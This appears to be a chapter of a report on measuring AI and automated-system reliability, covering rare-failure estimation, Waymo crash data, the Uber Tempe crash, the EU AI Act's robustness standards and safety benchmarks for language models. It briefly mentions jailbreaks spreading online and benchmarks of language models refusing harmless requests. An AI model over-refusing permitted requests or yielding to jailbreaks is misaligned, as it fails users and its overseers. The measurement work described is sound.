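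### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Multi-level splitting estimates a tiny probability by multiplying several larger ones. Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. The tester needs a measure of how close each input is to causing a failure, such as the margin by which the correct class outscores the highest-scoring alternative. A program draws random inputs, keeps the 10% with the smallest margins, and slightly alters those to make new ones. It repeats this until some margins fall below zero.

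In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the margin near (0.5, 0.2) is 2*x*₂. Suppose sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts *x*₂. The answer becomes wrong only if the noise lowers *x*₂ by at least 0.2, or four standard deviations, which happens about 3.2 times in 100,000. A direct test of 5,000 noisy inputs has an 85% chance of finding no failure. Splitting estimates the failure rate in stages. About 10% of noisy inputs have a margin below 0.27, and 10% of those have a margin below 0.17. Two more stages, each keeping the lowest 10%, bring the threshold to 0.09 and then 0.03. About 32% of the inputs below 0.03 have a margin below zero, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. Each stage needs only about 1,000 inputs, although generating new ones takes extra runs of the network.

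The estimate is valid only for the noise distribution the tester chose. The method also assumes that the margin shrinks gradually near a failure and that small alterations can reach every region where failures occur. If a small region of wrong answers lies among inputs with large margins, the program may discard everything near it. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical assessment includes this method.

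In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most extreme test results. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful response, even when it is far too small for that response to appear in a test. For a specific response, they can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They then examine how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

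Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halved as the number of queries grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 queries and about 10% among 100,000. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they started with.

The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries and that the pattern continues beyond the data. A new jailbreak that spreads online would violate the first assumption. The forecast is also sensitive to how the pattern continues. If the exponent shrank by 40% at each further step instead of 50%, the highest probability among 100,000 queries would be 3.6% instead of 10%.

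### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles. The intervals, calculated from Waymo's published figures, do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

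| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

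The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

Waymo chose the methods and has a stake in the result, but peer-reviewed journals have published earlier versions of the analysis, and outsiders can download the data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a more independent check, although it also uses Waymo's mileage figures.

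#### Differences in reporting

Companies have had to report even very minor contacts to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40).

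Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate, so the conclusion that Waymo crashes less often depends on leaving out minor crashes. But Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had overlooked about 140 reportable crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. Identifying crashes in which an airbag deployed requires less judgement, and Waymo's figures show a large reduction in those too.

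Results for particular kinds of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind at a rate 91% lower than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could have been well below the human rate or well above it. There were no deaths in the 50 million miles. A fleet with the human rate in the same places would have expected about 1.1 fatal crash involvements, with a one-in-three chance of none.

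#### Differences in roads, people and software

According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and the cities get little snow, so the results don't show how the cars would perform on freeways or in a Minnesota winter.

Even within one city, the choice of human benchmark matters. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo's benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. Waymo's own crash rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count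 includes injuries that people wouldn't report to the police.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate benchmark, but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

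Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, which gives it a larger sample but can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the injury-crash rate over its first 10 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69.

### Drift monitoring

To notice such a change, operators need to look at recent results separately. Drift is a gradual distribution shift while a system is in use. Operators can monitor for it by comparing recent inputs, outputs or errors with those from an earlier reference period.

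Inputs need no labels. One common measure is the population stability index, which sorts both sets of data into the same groups and computes

PSI = sum over all groups of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

where *e* is the group's earlier share and *a* its recent share. Suppose the tuberculosis program's patients were 50% young, 30% middle-aged and 20% old when the hospital validated it, and are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 deserve attention and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. A large shift may do no harm if the program works equally well at all ages. Concept shift can do harm without changing the index at all, because the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change.

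Monitoring errors is more informative but requires someone to check the answers. Suppose radiologists check 200 random images a week, and the program usually gets 5% wrong, or ten images. If the hospital investigates whenever they find at least 20 errors, it will have a false alarm about once in seven years. But if the error rate rises to 8%, the chance of an alarm each week is only 18%, so detection will take between five and six weeks on average. A cumulative-sum chart can raise an alarm after several slightly bad weeks, even if none would trigger one on its own. Each week, it adds the number of errors minus a chosen level, such as 13, to a running total, which resets to zero if it becomes negative.

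A system can distort the record by influencing the outcomes it predicts. If doctors respond to a sepsis alert with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

### Incident databases and missing denominators

A failure rate needs a count of failures and a measure of use, such as miles driven or requests answered. Incident databases usually contain only the count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The study found 89 reportable crashes of Waymo cars and 50 of Cruise cars, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

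The AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers many kinds of AI system, relies heavily on news reports. Such collections are better at showing what kinds of failure occur than how often they occur. If reports of chatbot harm doubled while the number of chatbot conversations quadrupled, reports per conversation would halve. Reports could also double because journalists took more interest in the subject.

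Researchers can compare the mix of crash types even without mileage data. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the NHTSA reports by crash type. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. This doesn't prove that driverless vehicles had fewer such crashes per mile, because the share would also be smaller if they had more crashes of other kinds.

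The reports also need cleaning. Jang started with 3,773 filings and was left with 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads in which the automated system was verifiably engaged. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. Jang attributes this mainly to operators recovering cars that can't resume automated driving, even when the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore make the automated cars look worse. Empty cars make them look better, and explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured someone.

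### The Tempe investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the companies involved, published its report in 2019.

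The car had radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
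| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software had detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

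After the software detected the danger, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had added to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator braked only after the collision. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car from 44 miles per hour in about 28 metres, and the car was still about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision.

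#### Measurements that would have revealed the fault

Detection tests would have missed the fault, because the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A test of label accuracy might have shown that the software struggled to label people pushing bicycles, but not that it discarded their past motion when their label changed. A high flip rate (the share of neighbouring frames in which an object's label differs) would have been a better warning.

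The most direct check would have been a metamorphic test of the path predictor. A tester takes a recording of someone crossing a road, changes the person's label partway through and keeps the positions the same. The predicted path should hardly change. A complete test would also stage crossings away from crosswalks and measure the time between detection and braking, which was 5.4 seconds in Tempe.

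None of these tests would have covered the operator. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Hazard analysis tries to find such problems before an accident. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each can fail and the consequences. They traditionally rank each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ranks to get a risk priority number (RPN). These rankings are invented for illustration:

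| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path predictor loses a pedestrian's motion history | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| Passenger's screen freezes | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

An engineer who works down the list from the highest RPN would fix the screen first. But the RPN multiplies ranks, which show only order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The RPN is also coarser than it looks, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks produce only 120 different products. In 2019, US and German car-industry groups replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that puts more emphasis on severity.

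ISO 26262, another car-industry standard, also uses a table. According to Lohn, it ranks hazards by severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard the driver would find it to keep control (1 to 3), and assigns a safety level from A to D (the strictest). The table gives the same result as adding the three ranks, with a total of 7 corresponding to A and 10 to D. Adding ranks makes sense if each step up multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor, because multiplying risks is equivalent to adding their logarithms, but the assumption that the factors are similar still needs to be justified.

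A second weakness of FMEA, which no scoring rule can correct, is that it starts from parts that fail. In Tempe, several parts worked as their designers had specified. The predictor discarded an object's old positions after its label changed, and the system delayed braking for the intended one second.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for unsafe control instead of broken parts. They first define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe and look for the causes.

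An action can be unsafe in four ways. For the Uber car's brakes, they are:

- The car doesn't brake when someone is crossing.
- It brakes when the road is clear, and another driver hits it from behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It stops braking too soon.

Uber's one-second delay reduced the second danger but increased the third. The analysis also covers the operator, who was supposed to step in when the software failed but got no alert from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the crossing, and that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

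STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show how often the late-braking problem occurs. Its results also depend on the analysts' imagination, and finding causes is much easier after an accident than before one. Its main use in measurement is to suggest tests. For example, "the car brakes too late" becomes a limit on braking time that testers can check in staged crossings.

### What a single case can show

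After the IIHS study appeared, Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of US state road-safety officials, as saying that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by an isolated incident. He is right about failure rates. If a fleet has driven 3 million miles with one death, the estimated rate is 33 deaths per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 186, which includes the human rate of 1.09. Even that interval is misleading if someone calculated it because of the death.

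A single incident can still prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe records showed that changing a pedestrian's label could erase their motion history, and later safe driving, however extensive, would not disprove this. Lohn points out that differences between human operators give some protection against all of them failing in the same way. Cars with identical software lack that protection, so a fault in one is a reason to check them all.

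The investigation can't show how often the fault would have caused a crash, which contributing factors mattered most in other crashes, or whether a repair is sufficient. Uber ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash, and the NTSB reported that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That result covers one pedestrian on one road at one speed. To find out whether the repair works in other conditions, testers have to vary the speed, the lighting, the person's path and what the person is carrying.

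## Standards and law: who sets the pass mark

Uber could measure how early its revised software would have braked in Tempe, but somebody has to judge whether that is early enough. A measurement becomes a requirement only when someone with authority specifies the test, sets a limit and decides what happens to a system that fails. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, requires accuracy and robustness but largely leaves the company that makes the system to set the limit.

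### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. Under Article 15:

- The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
- It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backup systems.
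- If it keeps learning after its release, the provider (the company responsible for it) must limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next.
- Its security measures must address attacks such as adversarial examples.
- The instructions for use must declare its accuracy and the metrics behind the figure.

Article 13 adds that the instructions must state the level of robustness the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

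Neither article specifies a metric or a number, so it is unclear whether the maker of the tuberculosis program could simply declare its Shenzhen accuracy to a US hospital. Tamponi and colleagues call the provisions vague. They note that the Act acknowledges the lack of measurement methods and has the European Commission work with others to develop them.

The Act does require a pass mark. Under Article 9, on risk management, providers must test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. But providers choose those metrics and thresholds, and they also carry out the official assessment for most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product.

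These requirements do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite delayed technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

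### The missing European standard

European law often states a goal and leaves the details to a harmonised standard. The Commission requests the standard, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law, unless the authorities can prove otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show in some other way that their level of robustness is "appropriate".

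The plan for the Article 15 standard has changed since work began. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, work on "Accuracy and robustness" started in May 2025, as Part 2 of a draft series numbered prEN 18229. A comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. By July, however, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and included no part on accuracy or robustness. Work began on 4 August 2026 on two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness, and neither has a published draft.

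DIN gives no reason for the split, which may have arisen because the Commission had requested accuracy and robustness as separate items (StandICT.eu, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*).

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets them publish a delayed AI standard without the usual final vote if its enquiry (a round of comments and voting by national bodies) is favourable. Their quality management standard entered enquiry in late 2025 and was published by July 2026. At that pace, a robustness draft would need to enter enquiry by about March 2027 to be published before the December deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it.

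### The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The third part of the ISO/IEC series on neural networks describes how to set and apply thresholds, but it still awaits formal approval. It would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the European bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it. The standard also covers only neural networks.

ISO/IEC describe five families of statistical measures:

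| Family | What the tester measures | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Fall in a task metric between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of test items on which the system responds wrongly to a known change | Pass if the share is below the threshold |
| Reliability engineering | Probability that the system violates a robustness property | Pass if the probability is below a critical value |
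| Separability | Estimated smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Compare models only |
| Curvature | How sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs bends | Compare models only |

The last two families of metrics can rank networks, but they cannot show whether a network is good enough. No one knows how to convert a curvature score into failures per thousand patients, so a regulator would have no basis for choosing a limit.

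The ISO/IEC draft, under reliability engineering, treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness, which is questionable. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and an overconfident network does this even when its answers are wrong.

For the three families with a pass rule, testers must set and justify the threshold in advance, normally when the project begins. If they haven't set one by then, ISO/IEC let developers set it during design, taking a baseline evaluation of performance into account. This exception weakens the rule, because developers who see the program lose 6 points in early trials could set the limit at 7 and still do so before the official test.

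ISO/IEC also require that two datasets used to measure a drop differ mainly in the condition under test. Comparing Shenzhen with a US hospital would probably break this rule, because several conditions change at once. If a network keeps learning in use, testers must assess each update on both the earlier and the new data.

### Deriving a threshold

Sometimes a suitable limit already exists. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep the dose within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

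In other cases, someone has to derive the limit from a decision about acceptable harm. Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 90% of tuberculosis cases unaided, while the program finds 95% on clean images. If the hospital decides that the program must do better than the radiologists, detector noise must not lower the program's sensitivity by 5 points or more. A clinic with no radiologist might reasonably accept a larger drop.

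The limit also needs a rule for sampling error. ISO/IEC's pass rule makes no allowance for it and only compares the measured drop with the threshold. Suppose the program's true sensitivity on noisy images is 88%, so it should fail. If the testers use images from 100 sick patients and take the 95% on clean images as exact, the program has a 23% chance of finding at least 91 cases and passing. With 1,000 sick patients, the chance falls to about 2%. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit, so that a provider couldn't benefit from the imprecision of a small test set.

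### General rules or rules for each field

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices and could lead to superficial compliance. Suppose the tuberculosis program loses 1 point of accuracy on brighter images, 3 points on compressed ones and 15 points at a new hospital. If the limit is 5 points, a provider that tests only brightness and compression will pass. ISO/IEC's draft requires the provider to document and justify its choice of perturbations, so an auditor could notice the omission. But the draft has no list for chest radiographs that the auditor could cite to show that the missing test was required.

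They propose keeping the general standards for shared terms and principles and adding two layers:

- **Standards for each field** would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and remedies. For CT scans, these could include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose.
- **A repository of methods**, maintained by the European standards organisations, would link those risks to suitable tests and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and share experience, including from regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise trials of new systems.

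The Commission's Joint Research Centre argues for general rules. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that it may not be possible to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It recommends a small number of requirements that apply across sectors and cover how providers should choose measures and what evidence they should record, with additions for particular fields where necessary. It also warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be counterproductive.

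The JRC is right that no single threshold would suit every system. A 5-point drop in accuracy may hardly matter in a film recommender, but in a sepsis alarm it could kill patients. That doesn't rule out a separate threshold for each kind of system, though. The stronger objection to the layered proposal is that standards for each field would add to the work of the standards committee, which hasn't yet produced a draft of even the general robustness standard under its new number.

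Tamponi and colleagues intend providers' contributions to the repository to be purely informative, and the JRC points out that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of compliance. The repository would help conscientious providers find good tests without preventing others from choosing easy ones.

### Spain's robustness guideline

AESIA wrote its guideline to help providers until the European standards are ready. It is not legally binding, but it is much more specific than Article 15. One example concerns software that judges whether a complaint is genuine or false. The worst error is to label a genuine complaint false, because nobody may then deal with it properly. To check that small differences in wording don't change the label, the provider follows these steps:

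1. Select equal numbers of genuine and false complaints from the verification data.
2. Take a broad collection of Spanish words.
3. Use it to create altered copies of each complaint, with 5% of the words changed at random.

A copy of a 200-word complaint differs from the original by ten words. The provider can then compare the labels of the copies with those of the originals. As in other metamorphic tests, people should read a sample of the copies, because a random replacement can change a detail that makes the complaint credible.

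The 5% is the size of the change, so the provider still has to choose and document a pass mark. It should also count the two kinds of changed label separately. Suppose the software labels 500 genuine and 500 false complaints correctly, but mislabels 30 when given one altered copy of each. The overall error rate is 3%. If 25 of those 30 are genuine complaints now labelled false, the rate for the error that matters most is 5% (25 of 500).

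AESIA calls the property in this example "sensitivity", whereas ISO/IEC would use "stability" for a label that doesn't change, so two providers could report the same test under different names. The guideline also names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but that number now refers to the draft on transparency.

### Aviation's numerical target

Aviation regulators do set a numerical limit. Under European and US guidance for large passenger aircraft, each possible catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure came from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic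 failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one per billion hours. Less severe failures may occur more often.

This derivation needs a historical accident rate, an agreed definition of catastrophe and a list of possible failures. Driverless cars come closest to meeting these conditions, because human crash rates supply a baseline. Regulators of hiring software have no comparable record of how often human recruiters wrongly reject people, and would first have to agree on what counts as a wrongful rejection.

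Testing alone can't establish a rate of one failure per billion hours, so aviation engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the known failure rates of the parts. Software has no such rates, because it fails through design errors and not wear, so regulators instead require stricter development and checking where a failure would be worse. A European robustness standard that tells providers how to choose and justify their tests would resemble this treatment of software. But most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems will judge for themselves whether they have passed, whereas an aviation authority has to approve a new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers.

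## Comparisons between measures: where they agree and where they clash

European law lets providers choose their own tests, which would matter little if every test ranked systems in the same order. To check whether the rankings agree, researchers have to apply several measures to the same systems.

### Five measures on the same image classifiers

In 2023, Corso and colleagues scored more than 500 image classifiers for wildlife-camera pictures, satellite images and tumour slides. They used five scores, each with a maximum of 1:

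- **Accuracy** on new images from the training source.
- **Shift robustness**, which is accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over two real shifts and one set of mild corruptions.
- **Adversarial robustness**, which is accuracy under AutoAttack at 3/255 divided by ordinary accuracy.
- **Calibration**, which is 1 minus twice the expected calibration error (ECE).
- **Detection** of out-of-distribution inputs, measured by AUROC and averaged over four detectors.

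R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line fitted to another score explains. Across ten pairs of scores on three datasets, 24 of the 30 R² values were below 0.2 and the highest was 0.37. With an R² of 0.2, using one score to predict the other reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The most consistent link was between shift robustness and calibration, with R² values from 0.20 to 0.32.

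These low values are compatible with the straight-line relationships that other researchers found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data. If every classifier kept exactly 80% of its accuracy after a shift, ordinary accuracy would perfectly predict accuracy on the shifted data. But every classifier would have a shift robustness score of 0.8, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. Corso and colleagues also subtracted each training technique's average before calculating the correlations. This removes any link that arises because one technique improves several scores at once, although a buyer comparing finished products would still see that link.

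Combining the outputs of several networks raised every score except detection, and increased the average of the five scores by about 0.12. Randomly altering the training images raised every score except ordinary accuracy, and increased the average by about 0.08. Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection also increased the average by about 0.08. These gains come from comparing only the best classifier from each group, which favours groups with more classifiers.

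Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which funded the study, advises regulators against a single test procedure for reliability. It reasons that if improving one measure usually leaves the others unchanged, it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in use. The argument extrapolates from five measured properties to unmeasured ones, so it justifies caution but doesn't show that better scores are worthless. CSET's summary also makes the measures look more separate than they were. It reports no clear improvement in calibration from altering the training images, whereas Corso and colleagues found the largest gains there.

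### Artificial corruption and natural shift

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption, pictures in altered artistic styles, and attacks. They found that robustness to these artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to seven natural shifts. Corso and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on mildly corrupted images predicted accuracy on real shifts less well than ordinary accuracy did. A strong link would have saved testers a lot of work, because blurring a thousand images is far easier than collecting a thousand from another hospital.

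A plausible reason is that a network can learn to ignore blur without learning what a chair looks like from above. Testing with blur still makes sense for a camera that often takes blurred pictures, but it can't replace a test at a new site.

Selecting natural photographs with a particular network can also make a test misleading. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among better ones, partly because of the selection rule.

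### What adversarial training costs

Accuracy and adversarial robustness can conflict when the most informative features are also the easiest to alter. Suppose an animal can be identified correctly 90% of the time from its shape and 95% of the time from a faint texture, and an attacker can change only the texture. A network that relies on texture has a clean accuracy of 95% but fails under attack, while one that relies on shape scores 90% with or without an attack. Corso and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between accuracy and robustness, with an R² of at most 0.15.

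The effect of adversarial training on shifted data varies more. On Corso and colleagues' wildlife pictures, it always reduced shift robustness as well as accuracy, but it had no consistent effect on the other two datasets. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks lost 8.5 points on one video collection but only 0.7 points on another.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They consider a classifier that can use a true feature, such as a bird's shape, or a shortcut, such as the background. Suppose the shape averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, while the background averages +0.5 and −0.5. An L∞ attack moves both features by the same amount, say 0.1, towards the other class. The shape loses 5% of its value and the background 20%, so a classifier trained on the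 attacked data relies more on the shape. If the background separates the classes more clearly than the shape does, the same training increases reliance on the background.

Calculations by Wang and colleagues show that adversarial training with L∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on balanced test data when the shortcut is only moderately reliable in training. Even with a very reliable shortcut, it can help if the true feature is easier to separate. L2 perturbations gave no dependable gain. The tests used only linear classifiers and simulated data. They show that adversarial training doesn't have to harm performance under shift, but not how often it helps with real photographs.

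### Eight safety benchmarks for language models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, asked up to 192 language models the questions from eight safety benchmarks, 5,255 in total. They analysed the answers with item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* for each question:

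probability of the desired answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 88% on a question with *a* = 2 but only 62% on one with *a* = 0.5, so the question with *a* = 2 separates models better.

The team estimated a separate ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns across the 134 models with complete scores. One dimension explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows the three groups.

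| Dimension | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so SORRY-Bench adds little to what HarmBench measures. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

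There is strong evidence against a single safety dimension, but less for these three in particular. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle whether there are two or three. The benchmarks in each group also share a scoring method that the other groups don't use, so some of the separation may come from the scoring rather than the models' behaviour. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same method would test this. The groups' names are also uncertain, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests but falls under "truthfulness".

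Three fixed tests of 25 questions each, under 2% of the total, were enough to estimate the three abilities. Their rankings of new models correlated with the full rankings at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so choosing the questions carefully mattered mainly for truthfulness. Any fault in the full test also carries over to a short one, which developers would have to recalibrate for future models.

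Many benchmark questions do little to distinguish models because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi et al., 2026) also reports that many safety scores are close to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well.

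Statistics on individual questions can also expose errors in answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking why brown rice can't speak correct English. The key ranks a response that invents a slang meaning for "brown rice" above one that calls the question nonsensical.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety score may rise only because models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this with 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

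Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated closely with capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore present a larger model's higher preference score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

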